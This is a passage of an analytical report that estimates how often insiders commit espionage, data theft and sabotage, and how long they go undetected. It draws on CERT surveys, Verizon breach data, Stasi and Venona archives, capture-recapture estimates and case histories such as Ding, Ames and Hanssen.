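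The surveys also counted more than deliberate betrayal, since CERT's definition of insider threat, like CISA's, includes accidents. Gardner and colleagues report that the most common insider incident in the 2017 edition was the exposure of sensitive information, which can easily happen by accident. Organizations reported their own incidents and did not have to provide evidence. Respondents could not identify the source of 30 percent of their security incidents in 2004 and 15 percent in 2006.

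### From organizations to people

We can't compare the figure of 45 percent of organizations with an espionage rate per person without knowing how many people the organizations employ and how many incidents each one had. The surveys include neither number, so we have to assume both.

Suppose first that every organization has 5,000 staff. Dividing 0.45 by 5,000 gives 90 incidents per million employee-years, but this treats each affected organization as if it had exactly one incident. Some will have had several. The usual way to allow for this is a Poisson model, which assumes that incidents happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the average is λ incidents per organization per year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−λ). Here 55 percent of organizations had none:

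e^(−λ) = 0.55, so λ = −ln(0.55) = 0.598 incidents per organization per year

0.598 ÷ 5,000 employees = 0.00012, or 120 incidents per million employee-years

Under this model 55 percent of organizations have no incident in a given year, 33 percent have one and 12 percent have two or more.

The figure of 5,000 is a guess, and it affects the estimate more than the differences between survey years do. The table gives incidents per million employee-years for other sizes.

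| Organizations with an incident | 1,000 staff | 5,000 staff | 10,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (lowest year) | 416 | 83 | 42 |
| 45% (average) | 598 | 120 | 60 |
| 55% (highest year) | 799 | 160 | 80 |

Real organizations also differ in size, which raises the estimate even if the average size is correct. If half have 500 staff and half have 9,500, nearly all the small ones will report no incident, while the large ones will often have several but still count only once each. For 45 percent of all organizations to report an incident, the rate would have to be about 178 per million employees. Differences in how well organizations are run have a similar effect. If half have a 10 percent chance of an incident each year and half have an 80 percent chance, the average is still 45 percent, but the rate rises to about 171 per million.

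Some of the people responsible aren't on the payroll. In SEI's analysis of supply chain cases, 20 percent of the malicious insiders were contractors, consultants or other business partners of the victim. If the proportion was the same in the surveys, the rate for an organization's own employees would fall from 120 to 96. Saboteurs in CERT's cases are typically former employees, who also aren't in a headcount. Given all this, the true figure for the kind of incident the surveys counted could easily be half of 120 or several times 120.

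Surveys that security vendors pay for tend to give far higher numbers. Gardner and colleagues cite one by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which 60 percent of organizations had at least twenty insider incidents a year. In an organization with 5,000 staff, twenty incidents a year is 4,000 per million employee-years, more than thirty times the estimate above. But Ponemon recruited organizations that had already suffered a serious insider incident, and most of the incidents it counted were negligence. Its sponsors also stood to gain from alarming figures, which help to sell security products. The State of Cybercrime surveys had vendors as partners in some years too, including Forcepoint and KnowBe4, but CERT and the Secret Service were involved throughout. A vendor's survey can still be useful for comparing types of incident within its own sample, but it is a poor basis for estimating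 how often incidents happen elsewhere.

### What breach data add

The State of Cybercrime series ended in 2018. The best-known source of more recent evidence is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which draws on almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensics firms. It covers more than 31,000 security incidents from late 2024 to late 2025. More than 22,000 of them were breaches, meaning that someone unauthorized definitely obtained data.

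People inside the victim organization caused 12 percent of these breaches, down from 18 percent a year earlier, and most did so by mistake. Verizon attributes 1,750 breaches to errors such as sending data to the wrong person, and 766 to privilege misuse, where insiders knowingly abused their access. Even misuse is often fairly innocent. The motive was convenience in 60 percent of misuse breaches, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Money was the motive in 33 percent, and espionage and grudges in 4 percent each.

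These figures are good evidence of what insiders do, but they can't replace the surveys as evidence of how often insiders do it. Verizon doesn't know how many organizations its contributors watch or how many people work there. It gives only the share of breaches that insiders caused, which also depends on how many breaches outsiders caused. Verizon's *Insider Threat Report* (2019) attributed 276 of the 2,216 breaches in its 2018 data, or about 12 percent, to privilege misuse. By 2026 the share had dropped to about 3 percent, although the number of misuse breaches had nearly tripled to 766. Verizon had begun collecting bulk data on ransomware and extortion campaigns, which added thousands of attacks by outsiders. It also warns that the misuse figures are affected by changes in who contributes data and how well those contributors detect malicious insiders.

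One of Verizon's contributors, the Swedish company NetClean, does know the size of its population. Across almost 270,000 work computers, it found that about one employee in 500, or 2,000 per million, had accessed extremist, exploitative or similarly compromising material. Serious misconduct can therefore turn out to be common when someone measures it directly. These employees had made themselves vulnerable to blackmail, but there is no sign that more than a few, if any, had betrayed their employer.

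### Why the rate is so much higher than for espionage

At 120 per million employee-years, insider incidents in the surveys are about 350 times as common as known espionage among cleared Americans. Verizon's breakdown makes it possible to estimate how much of the difference comes from accidents and shortcuts. Errors and misuse together caused 2,516 breaches, of which misuse was 30 percent, and roughly 40 percent of misuse had a motive other than convenience. If the surveyed organizations had the same mix:

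120 × 0.30 × 0.40 = about 15 per million employee-years

This is probably a better starting point than 120 for estimating how often employees deliberately steal data or sabotage systems. It is still more than 40 times the espionage rate. The adjustment is crude because it applies proportions from one set of organizations to another, and because breaches are only one kind of incident. Sabotage that destroys data without disclosing any, for example, is not a breach. Some survey respondents may also have reported only deliberate acts, in which case removing just the convenience cases would leave 48 per million. A range of 15 to 50 per million therefore seems reasonable.

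Several things could explain the remaining gap. Most deliberate data theft is much less serious than spying. A salesperson who takes a customer list to a new job risks a lawsuit, needs no foreign contact and may believe that the list is partly their own work. Companies also vet people far less thoroughly than governments do. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities as work still to be done, even though foreign governments want AI companies' secrets. Finally, a manager can report an insider incident in a survey on suspicion alone, whereas PERSEREC requires a conviction or clear evidence.

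There is no good way to divide the gap among these causes, so we can't attribute the difference between 15 and 0.34 to vetting alone. The surveys may be more like clearance revocations (about 800 to 900 per million cleared people) than espionage, since the surveys and revocations both cover many lesser failings.

### Three recent cases

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train large AI models. Meanwhile, he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and he later founded his own company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded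 the files to his own computer. Much of this fits CERT's profile of a data thief as a current employee in a technical job who is preparing to leave.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. The judge let the theft counts stand, although he considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing. The ruling would remove him from a list of economic espionage convictions after seven months, although what he did hasn't changed.

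The case also illustrates the limits of surveys, in which a company answers "yes" once no matter how many incidents it had. Google's parent company has roughly 180,000 employees. It would average about 22 insider incidents a year at a rate of 120 per million employee-years, and about three deliberate ones at 15 per million.

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defense contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for Western governments. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of trade secret theft. Over three years he had stolen at least eight components of exploits, programs that use software flaws to break into computers or phones, and sold them to a Russian broker for promised payments of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The broker openly said that its customers included the Russian government. Williams's case looks much more like spying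 than Ding's does, but prosecutors charged him only with theft, so it would count as ordinary corporate crime in a tally based on charges.

In sabotage cases, it is also unclear what to count as one incident. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who had worked for a contractor that handled data for dozens of federal agencies. The job gave them access to government databases, even though they had pleaded guilty in 2015 to charges that included conspiring to break into State Department computers. The contractor fired both in February 2025. Within minutes, according to prosecutors, Muneeb began deleting about 96 databases of government information, and then asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. A database of offenders like PERSEREC's would count up to two people, while a survey might count one contractor or every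 agency that lost data.

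## Estimating how many insiders are never caught

The espionage rates above count only people who were caught. Correcting them requires estimating what share of spies were never caught. The best evidence comes from two occasions when outsiders read a spy service's secrets: the collapse of East Germany, and the American decryption of Soviet cables from the 1940s. Neither is conclusive, but together they suggest that the true rate of espionage among Americans with security clearances is between two and ten times the known rate.

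The correction itself is easy. If u is the undetected share,

true cases = known cases ÷ (1 − u)

If the undetected share, u, is 50 percent, the estimated total is 2 times the number of known cases. The multiplier rises to 4 at 75 percent and 10 at 90 percent. Small errors in u matter most when u is high. Going from 90 to 95 percent doubles the multiplier, while going from 10 to 15 percent hardly changes it.

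### East Germany's agents in the West

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, had about 3,000 West German agents in the late 1980s and about 12,000 over the 40 years of German division, according to Herbstritt's *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter von Stasi und Securitate in der Bundesrepublik* (2017). Prosecutors investigated about 3,000 of these agents in the 1990s, after East Germany collapsed, and charged about 500.

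These totals are estimates, because no complete list of agents survives. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch, the HVA, destroyed almost its entire archive in the first half of 1990. Historians have pieced the network together from trial evidence, the files of other Stasi departments and Rosenholz, a microfilmed card index that reached the CIA. According to *The “Rosenholz-Archives” Myth and Reality* (2012), the index has 293,000 cards naming people who interested the HVA for any reason, and a card alone doesn't show that someone was an agent.

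Misreading such records can greatly inflate a count. In 2008 a motion in the German parliament claimed that the Stasi had registered 43 members of the 1969–1972 parliament as informal collaborators. The agency in charge of the Stasi files had found far fewer registrations, and concluded that at most five of those members had knowingly worked for the Stasi. *Der Deutsche Bundestag 1949 bis 1989 in den Akten* (2013), a study that parliament commissioned, corrected the error. It also checked all 2,190 people who sat in parliament between 1949 and 1989 against Rosenholz, and for 94 percent found either no card or only an uninformative one.

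Five members out of 518 is still about 1 percent, far higher than any rate in the American figures. But members of parliament do not go through the security vetting that cleared staff do, and few parliaments have attracted so much attention from a foreign intelligence service.

### How many West Germany had already caught

The undetected share depends on how many of the 12,000 had been found by West German counterintelligence before 1990, and there seems to be no official total. When members of parliament asked in 2023 how many spies the authorities had unmasked and convicted since 1960, the government replied that the federal prosecutor had statistics only from 2010 onward (Bundesregierung, *Spionagetätigkeiten in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*).

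Cold War arrest figures are no substitute. Time's *The Biggest Net*, from the early 1960s, reported that West Germany had arrested more than 18,000 communist spies in nine years. That is one and a half times the number of West Germans who worked for the Stasi in 40 years, so most of those arrested must have been other people, such as East Germans sent across the border, agents of other communist services and suspects the police soon released. A document in the CIA's files gives 4,025 espionage cases for 1963 alone, which must also include many minor or mistaken ones.

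The number of agents still working gives a minimum for the undetected share without relying on conviction figures. About 3,000 of the 12,000 agents were still working in the late 1980s, so at least a quarter had escaped detection until then.

Narrowing the range further takes an assumption about the courts. Marxen et al. (2007), in *Die Strafverfolgung von DDR-Unrecht*, give the federal prosecutor's figures for January 1991 to July 1997, when courts sentenced 245 West Germans for spying for East Germany:

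245 people ÷ 6.6 years = 37 per year

Suppose that courts had worked at the same pace for the previous 40 years. They could have been slower, since they had no Stasi files to use as evidence, or faster, since the statute of limitations ruled out older cases in the 1990s. The table allows for half and double the pace.

| Assumed convictions per year | Convictions over 40 years | Share of 12,000 never convicted | Multiplier |
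|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5 | 740 | 94% | 16 |
| 37 | 1,480 | 88% | 8 |
| 74 | 2,960 | 75% | 4 |

The share of agents never convicted is higher than the share never detected, because authorities often know about a spy without securing a conviction. In the 1990s, for example, prosecutors had names, witnesses and some of the Stasi's own paperwork, yet they charged only about one in six of the West Germans they investigated. The Bundesregierung's *Stand der Verfahren und Verurteilungen wegen Agententätigkeit* (1995) shows that the federal prosecutor had dropped 396 such investigations by May 1995, and that no West German agent in the prosecutor's own cases had been acquitted. The cases that reached court probably had strong evidence, while many of the others probably involved weak evidence or trivial offenses. If West German counterintelligence had identified two agents for every one that a court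 convicted, the middle multiplier would fall from 8 to 4.

### How many of them were insiders

Many of the 12,000 had no privileged access. According to Herbstritt, they ranged in age from 16 to 80 and included petty criminals, businessmen who smuggled technology, and informers who only scouted addresses and neighborhoods. Their motives varied, and only about 15 percent of those charged had started purely for material gain.

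Narrower counts are closer to the number of relevant insiders. According to Stasi-Mediathek, the online archive of Stasi records, the HVA had 1,550 West German agents in 1989 and about 6,000 over 40 years. Schäfer (2002), in *Stasi Files and GDR Espionage Against the West*, breaks down part of the network by target. In 1988 the HVA's military espionage department ran 74 West German citizens, and the department for NATO and the European Community had 72 agents on file. East Germany's separate military intelligence service had another 138 agents in West Germany in 1989. Even these lists include both people who held secrets and people who only knew someone who did.

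The clearest insiders are the officers of West Germany's own secret services, and Schäfer describes five who worked for the East over long periods:

- Heinz Felfe ran counterespionage against the Soviet Union at the foreign intelligence service, the BND, while working for the KGB. The West Germans arrested him in 1961.
- Gabriele Gast, a BND analyst, became deputy head of its Soviet division. The police arrested her in October 1990.
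- Alfred Spuhler worked in the BND division that handled sources in communist countries. The police arrested him in November 1989, as East Germany was collapsing.
- Klaus Kuron, an officer in the domestic service, offered himself to the Stasi in 1982. His employer learned of it only as East Germany fell apart.
- Joachim Krase, deputy chief of military counterintelligence, worked for the Stasi from 1973 until he died in 1988.

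Counterintelligence caught one of the five, Felfe, before the East German state began to collapse, which implies a multiplier of about 5. The sample is tiny, and the estimate is probably too high because historians write about the spies who lasted and tend to ignore clerks caught in their first month.

In a similar case at NATO headquarters, an agent with the cover name "Topas" passed at least 1,047 secret documents to East Berlin. Western investigators knew the cover name fairly early and searched hard, but according to *The “Rosenholz-Archives” Myth and Reality* they identified him as Rainer Rupp only with the help of the card index, and arrested him in July 1993. If the HVA had managed to destroy every copy of the index, he might still be unidentified.

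West Germany is also close to a worst case. Both German states shared a language, and many families had members on each side. Maddrell, in *Cooperation between the HVA and the KGB, 1951-89*, calls this the most severe security problem any Western state faced in the Cold War. The HVA's agents inside West German counterintelligence warned it whenever one of its spies was at risk. A country whose counterintelligence is less compromised should catch a larger share of the spies working against it.

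### Soviet sources in the United States

The American evidence begins with Venona, a US Army project to decrypt cables that Soviet intelligence officers had exchanged with Moscow, mostly between 1942 and 1945. John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, in *Venona: Decoding Soviet Espionage in America* (1999), count 349 American citizens and residents in the cables who had covert ties to Soviet intelligence. Investigators and historians had identified 171 of them, and the other 178 were known only by their cover names.

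A second source is the notebooks of Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer who copied extracts from the agency's archive in the 1990s. *Spies: The Rise and Fall of the KGB in America* (2009), which he published with Haynes and Klehr, reports that more than 500 Americans helped Soviet intelligence, mainly in the 1930s and 1940s.

American courts convicted about ten of these people of espionage, including Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, and a few more of lesser offenses such as perjury, as in the case of the diplomat Alger Hiss. Taking 15 as a rough total:

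349 ÷ 15 = 23

500 ÷ 15 = 33

A multiplier of 23 or 33 is far too high here, because it counts everyone who escaped conviction as undetected. The FBI knew about many of them. In 1951 it questioned Theodore Hall, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets from Los Alamos, but the main evidence against him was in the cables, and the government would not reveal in court that it could read them. William Weisband, a linguist at the Army's codebreaking agency, had already told the Soviets about the project. He lost his job and served a year in prison for contempt of court, but prosecutors never charged him with spying.

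Counting everyone identified by name gives a much lower figure:

349 ÷ 171 = 2.0

This estimate is too low, because the 349 are only those who appear in readable cables. The codebreakers could read almost half of the KGB's 1944 traffic between New York and Moscow, but less than 2 percent of the 1942 traffic. Anyone who was active mainly in 1942, or whose handlers seldom cabled about them, is probably missing. The FBI also had unusual help from the cables and from defectors such as Elizabeth Bentley, a courier who named dozens of sources in 1945. It would have identified far fewer than 171 without that help.

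Critics such as the journalist Victor Navasky objected that the list of 349 mixes spies with people who may only have talked to Soviet officials. Few of the 349 had gone through anything like modern clearance vetting.

Later discoveries about the Soviet bloc's American agents are more relevant to people with security clearances, and they suggest a lower multiplier. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, brought a large collection of notes to Britain in 1992. The notes helped the FBI catch Robert Lipka, who had been a clerk at the National Security Agency in the 1960s, and George Trofimoff, a retired Army Reserve colonel. A KGB file that the United States bought from a former Russian officer exposed Hanssen. According to Schäfer, the Rosenholz films led the FBI to Theresa Squillacote, who was then working in the Pentagon, and her husband, Kurt Stand.

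Herbig lists 101 Americans who held clearances when they began spying between 1947 and 1989. If the right multiplier for that period were 10, about 900 more would have stayed hidden. Even a partial look into the other side's files would probably have exposed dozens of new names, but the public record shows only a handful. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Mitrokhin's notes stop in the mid-1980s and often give only code names, and the government may have dealt with some people quietly. Still, the small number of new names is a good reason to doubt that the United States did as badly at catching spies in the late Cold War as West Germany did.

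### Estimating a total from two lists

Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and they solve it with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a third of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. For any two independent lists of sizes A and B that share C names,

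total ≈ A × B ÷ C

Take the invented agency from earlier, where 40 employees began spying over ten years and courts convicted 12 of them. Suppose a defector arrives with a list of ten of the agency's spies, and three of those are among the 12. The courts had therefore found three-tenths of the defector's spies. If they had found three-tenths of all spies, the total is

12 × 10 ÷ 3 = 40

The two lists contain 19 different people between them, so 21 spies remain unknown.

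With lists this short, chance matters a great deal. An overlap of two people would have given a total of 60, and an overlap of four would have given 30. Statisticians often use a version of the formula, due to Douglas Chapman, that reduces the bias in small samples:

(A + 1) × (B + 1) ÷ (C + 1) − 1 = 13 × 11 ÷ 4 − 1 = about 35

The margin of error runs from the 19 already known to about 56.

A bigger problem is that lists of spies are almost never independent. Counterintelligence officers act on what defectors tell them. Suppose the agency gives the defector's list to prosecutors, who then convict five more of the people on it. There are now 17 convictions and eight shared names, and the estimate becomes

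17 × 10 ÷ 8 = 21

The agency has as many spies as before, but the method now finds only about half of them.

Differences between spies cause the same error even when the two lists are compiled independently. If 20 of the 40 spies are careless, with a 50 percent chance of appearing on each list, and the other 20 are careful, with a 5 percent chance, each list would contain 11 names on average, and about five would be on both. The formula would then give 24 instead of 40, because the careless spies often appear on both lists while the careful ones rarely appear on either. A spy who could never appear on either list adds nothing to the estimate.

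Other kinds of dependence push the estimate too high. A defector from Russian intelligence and a defector from Chinese intelligence would probably name entirely different people, and with no overlap the formula gives no finite answer. If one list has a person's real name and the other has only a cover name, an analyst may count that person as two, which also shrinks the overlap and inflates the estimate.

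Venona and the Vassiliev notebooks are poor choices for the two lists because they are far from independent. Both derive from the KGB's own records, so an agent who generated a lot of paperwork is likely to appear in both, and historians used the notebooks to put names to cover names in the cables. A large overlap between them is therefore weak evidence of how many Soviet sources appear in neither. Capture-recapture is better suited to finding a minimum, because when the likely dependence between lists increases their overlap, the real total is probably higher than the formula gives.

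### What companies keep to themselves

Sabotage or data theft at a company can go uncounted because the company never notices it, or notices and tells nobody. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), an early report by CERT and the US Secret Service, gives several reasons why companies keep quiet: the damage is too small to prosecute, the evidence is too weak, or managers fear bad publicity.

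Keeney and colleagues studied 49 acts of sabotage from 1996 to 2002, which they found through news reports, court databases and Secret Service files. They warn that these may not be typical of the cases that never reached such sources. One of their cases shows how easily an incident can stay out of court records. A city government passed over an employee for promotion to finance director, and the day before the new director started, the employee deleted files from two computers. Investigators worked out who had done it, but the city let the employee resign and nobody brought charges.

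In the surveys that CERT helped to run around 2010, organizations said they handled roughly 70 percent of insider incidents internally, without legal action. A count based on court cases would therefore miss at least seven in ten of the incidents that companies know about:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 3.3

The 3.3 multiplier applies only to counts based on court cases. The range of 15 to 50 deliberate incidents per million employee-years came from a survey in which companies could report incidents they had kept from the police, so multiplying it by 3.3 would count those incidents twice.

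The survey range still omits incidents that companies never noticed, and no opened archive shows how many there are. The undetected share is probably much higher for data theft than for sabotage. Most of the sabotage in the study by Keeney and colleagues came to light when a system failed or behaved oddly, so a saboteur can hide their identity more easily than the damage. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so there may be no disruption to reveal the theft. A single correction for both would therefore be misleading.

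### A multiplier for the known espionage rate

The archive evidence gives very different multipliers depending on what counts as a known case.

| Evidence | Known cases | Multiplier | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germans working for the Stasi | Assumed convictions before 1990 | 4 to 16 | Too high |
| Officers of West German secret services | Caught before East Germany's collapse | 5 | Too high |
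| Americans in the Venona cables | Convictions | 23 | Far too high |
| Americans in the Venona cables | Identified by name | 2 | Too low |

The multiplier for PERSEREC's count should be smaller than the multiplier for a count of convictions, because PERSEREC uses broader criteria and already counts some of the spies whom the opened archives exposed.

An estimate of 2 to 10 spies for every one caught seems reasonable. A ratio below 2 would require counterintelligence to catch more than half of all spies, a larger share than the FBI managed for the people in Venona, even with their handlers' cables. A ratio above 10 would require the United States to catch a smaller share than the middle estimate for West Germany, where the Stasi had agents inside counterintelligence. It would also be hard to explain why the KGB and Stasi files exposed so few additional cleared Americans. An analyst who needs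 a single number could use 4 or 5, which is close to the geometric mean of 2 and 10.

Applied to the known rate of 0.3 to 0.6 per million person-years, the range gives

0.3 × 2 = 0.6 per million person-years

0.6 × 10 = 6 per million person-years

Over a thirty-year career, that is between one in 56,000 and one in 5,600 cleared people. Among roughly 4.1 million cleared Americans, it means 2 to 25 new spies a year, most of whom the public would never hear about. Even the highest estimate is well below the survey-based rate of deliberate misconduct at companies.

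The multiplier suits people who spy for foreign governments better than people who leak to the press, because the government can see from a published leak that someone has betrayed it, and investigators can then look at who had access to the document. The multiplier also applies to a population as a whole, and the hidden spies are unlikely to resemble the known ones. They probably include fewer amateurs who never manage to pass a secret and more people backed by a professional intelligence service, so hidden cases may do more damage on average.

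All of this evidence comes from the Cold War or earlier. Since then, user monitoring and continuous vetting should have raised the share of spies who get caught. But a spy can now remove on a thumb drive the documents that would once have filled a truck, and can contact a foreign service online without meeting anyone. Researchers can't test whether detection has improved, because China's intelligence archives have never been open to outsiders and Russia's have been closed again for decades.

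The multiplier also depends on how long ago the spying began, since the authorities have had less time to find recent spies. A rate based on recent cases needs a larger multiplier than one based on cases from the 1980s, even if counterintelligence is as good now as it was then.

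## Measuring how long insiders go undetected

Americans known to have begun spying since 1990 were arrested, on average, just under three years after their first act. Spies in earlier decades lasted longer, but the recorded difference is too large because the recent spies who last longest may not have been caught yet. Leakers who copy files in bulk tend to go undetected for months and are usually discovered because the material is published. Sabotage is often discovered within hours. Data thieves at companies range from people stopped at the airport to people who sold secrets for years.

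### Durations in the PERSEREC cases

Herbig also records how long PERSEREC's 209 offenders spied.

| Began spying | Passed nothing before interception | Under 1 year | 1 year to just under 5 | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 6 (9%) | 14 (20%) | 23 (34%) | 25 (37%) |
| 1980–1989 | 29 (39%) | 10 (13%) | 16 (22%) | 19 (26%) |
| 1990–2015 | 19 (28%) | 14 (21%) | 22 (33%) | 12 (18%) |

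The share of spies who were active for five years or more halved between the first group and the last, which Herbig calls heartening for counterespionage.

To turn the bottom row into an average, we need a typical duration for each column. Reasonable choices are zero for people who passed nothing, six months for those who spied for under a year, three years for the next column and ten years for the last, which has no upper limit:

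(19 × 0 + 14 × 0.5 + 22 × 3 + 12 × 10) ÷ 67 = 193 ÷ 67 = 2.9 years

The ten years is a guess, but Herbig also lists when each person began and when the authorities arrested them. Those intervals total about 185 years for the 67 people, an average of 2.8 years each. The median is lower, at about two years, because a few long careers pull the average up. The 12 long-lasting spies averaged only 7.5 years, but some people who passed nothing or stopped early still were not arrested for years.

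Arrests come slightly later than discovery. The FBI had identified Aldrich Ames as a spy by March 1993 but spent most of a year gathering evidence before arresting him. An arrest can also come years after the insider stopped. Hassan Abujihaad, a Navy signalman, corresponded with a jihadist website in 2000 and 2001 and left the Navy in 2002, but was not arrested until 2007. The 2.8 years is therefore closer to time undetected than to time active.

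Multiplying new cases per year by average duration gives the number of offenders at large at any moment:

67 people ÷ 26 years × 2.8 years = about 7

If the 37 people who held clearances spied for as long as the rest, about four of the seven held clearances, or roughly one per million clearance holders. The archive evidence suggested that 2 to 25 cleared Americans become spies each year, whether or not they are caught. If each spied for 2.8 years, 6 to 70 would be active at any moment, and more if those who are never caught spy for longer.

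Seven is also too low as a count of known offenders, because it leaves out everyone who began before 1990. On 1 January 2000, 22 people on Herbig's list had begun spying and not yet been arrested. Only eight belonged to the recent group, and the other 14 included Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes, who had started by the mid-1980s. Some of the 22 had stopped spying by then, but the gap between seven and 22 illustrates why the formula needs a steady state. Unusually many people began spying in the 1980s, and those who lasted longest were still undiscovered well after the number of new cases had fallen.

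### Two biases in duration figures

Spies who have not yet been caught are missing from the data. Among spies who began recently, those who will go undetected longest are the most likely to be missing, so recent spies appear to go undetected for less time than they actually do.

An earlier PERSEREC report shows how large this effect can be. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) included 48 people who had begun in the 1980s (one of them in 1990). Four of them, or 8 percent, had lasted five years or more. By the time of Herbig's report, the 1980s group had grown to 74, and 19 of them, or 26 percent, had lasted that long. The number intercepted before passing anything rose only from 28 to 29, because those cases had come to light immediately. PERSEREC had also widened its criteria, which accounts for some of the new names. Wood and Wiskoff had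 warned that later discoveries could change the percentages for the 1980s, though they did not expect their main findings to change.

Herbig's list includes 37 people who had begun spying by 1 January 1985 but had not yet been caught. By mid-1991, when Wood and Wiskoff closed their database, the authorities had caught 18 of them. The other 19 were discovered later, the last in 2009.

The same bias probably explains much of the latest fall, from 26 to 18 percent. By the dates on Herbig's list, 8 of the 28 people who began in the 1990s (29 percent) lasted at least five years, which is no lower than in the 1980s. Of the 39 who began in 2000 or later, only four (10 percent) did. The whole decline therefore comes from this last group, which investigators had had the least time to find. More people from both periods have been caught since, including Peter Debbins, a former Army officer who began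 working with Russian military intelligence in 1996, and Alexander Ma, a former CIA officer who began passing secrets to China in 2001. The FBI arrested both in August 2020. The earlier fall, from 37 to 26 percent, is harder to explain this way, since investigators had at least 25 years to find anyone who began in the 1980s. Even so, they had missed a few very old cases, such as that of Victor Manuel Rocha, a former ambassador arrested in 2023 who had been working for Cuba since at least 1981.

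A snapshot of everyone spying on one day has the opposite bias, because a spy who lasts ten years is ten times as likely to be in it as one who lasts a year. The 12 long-lasting spies in the recent group were 18 percent of its members but accounted for about 90 of its 185 years at large, so they made up about half of the group's spies at large on an average day. Weighting each person by time at large gives an average career of about 5.6 years, twice the unweighted average.

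The agents whom East Germany's collapse exposed were a snapshot of this kind, so their long careers are weak evidence of how long a typical recruit lasted. To estimate how long people who start spying go undetected, an analyst should average over everyone who started in a given period, early enough that most of them have come to light. An analyst assessing the spies an agency may have today should expect a larger proportion of long careers than in that group.

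### Long careers and bulk disclosures

The best-known American cases vary greatly in how long they lasted. The first five people in this table worked for a foreign government over many years, and the last three copied large numbers of files that soon became public.

| Person | Access | From first act to exposure | What exposed the person | What others had missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Walker | Navy communications and cipher keys | 17 years (1968–1985) | His former wife told the FBI | The FBI office that took her report filed it without action at first |
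| Aldrich Ames | CIA files on Soviet agents | 9 years (1985–1994) | An inquiry into lost agents, then his bank records | He had paid cash for a house |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI files on Soviet and Russian spying | 21 years (1979–2001) | A KGB file | His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, had raised concerns in 1990 |
| Ana Montes | Defense Intelligence Agency reporting on Cuba | About 17 years (1984–2001) | Intercepted Cuban messages | A colleague had reported her in 1996 |
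| Victor Manuel Rocha | State Department and White House papers | 42 years (1981–2023) | A tip, then an undercover FBI agent | The CIA had received a warning in 2006 |
| Chelsea Manning | Classified military networks in Iraq | 6 months (2009–2010) | An online acquaintance told the Army | Nobody noticed the copying, and superiors knew of serious personal problems |
| Edward Snowden | National Security Agency (NSA) systems, as an administrator | About 11 months (2012–2013) | Press reports, after which he named himself | Nobody noticed the copying |
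| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard intelligence network, as a technician | About 15 months (2022–2023) | Files spread beyond a private chat group | Supervisors had caught him taking notes and warned him |

Several of these durations need qualifying. Walker retired from the Navy in 1976 but kept spying through other people's access. By Herbig's dates, he recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth in 1975, his brother in 1981 and his son in 1983. Hanssen spied in three separate periods totaling about ten years, so he was undetected for about twice as long as he was active. Herbig dates the start of Montes's spying to 1980, but most accounts say she was recruited in 1984, shortly before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency. Rocha left the State Department in 2002, and much less is public about what he passed on than about what the others did.

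In most of the long cases, someone had reason for suspicion years before the arrest. According to Taylor and Snow's *Cold War Spies* (1997), the FBI was looking for a spy inside the CIA by 1987, dropped the search in 1989 and resumed it in 1991. Meanwhile Ames, whose salary was $62,000, paid $540,000 in cash for a house. After his arrest, investigators realized that he could not have caused all the losses, but they spent years suspecting an innocent CIA officer when the other spy was Hanssen, at the FBI. The Associated Press reports that the CIA did not believe the 2006 warning about Rocha, which came from a Cuban defector through a retired CIA officer. Well-founded suspicions are easier to recognize in hindsight, because the same offices also received many reports about people who turned out to be loyal.

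Manning, Snowden and Teixeira went undetected for much shorter periods, but their employers' monitoring had little to do with that. WikiLeaks began publishing Manning's material about three months before the arrest. A House Intelligence Committee report dates the start of Snowden's mass downloading to July 2012, and the first newspaper stories appeared in June 2013. Reuters reported that the NSA had not yet installed its newest anti-leak software at the Hawaii site where he worked. Teixeira shared secrets with an online group for more than a year before members passed them on and they reached the wider internet. Any of the three might have gone undetected for far longer if they had quietly given the same files to a foreign government. Leak cases are therefore weak evidence that monitoring catches spies quickly.

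### How spies are found

Spies come to light in several ways, and each way tends to find them at a different stage.

Stings mostly catch beginners. Someone who volunteers to spy has to contact a foreign government, and the FBI watches the obvious places to do that. Of the 139 Americans charged with spying in Taylor and Snow's database, at least 16 had phoned or walked into the Soviet embassy since 1976. In each case, FBI agents met the would-be seller, bought the material and made an arrest. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defense contractor Northrop, offered radar secrets for $25,000 to a man he took for a KGB officer. Robert Haguewood told a stranger in a bar, an off-duty policeman, that he wanted to sell secrets.

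People whom a foreign intelligence service recruits can skip this dangerous first step. In Wood and Wiskoff's data, 44 percent of volunteers failed at the first attempt, compared with 12 percent of people recruited by family or friends and 4 percent of the 26 recruited by foreign intelligence. Of those 26, 42 percent lasted five years or more. Experience also helped. Among military spies, 10 of the 13 in the lowest ranks failed at the first attempt, but none of the 11 senior sergeants, petty officers and warrant officers did.

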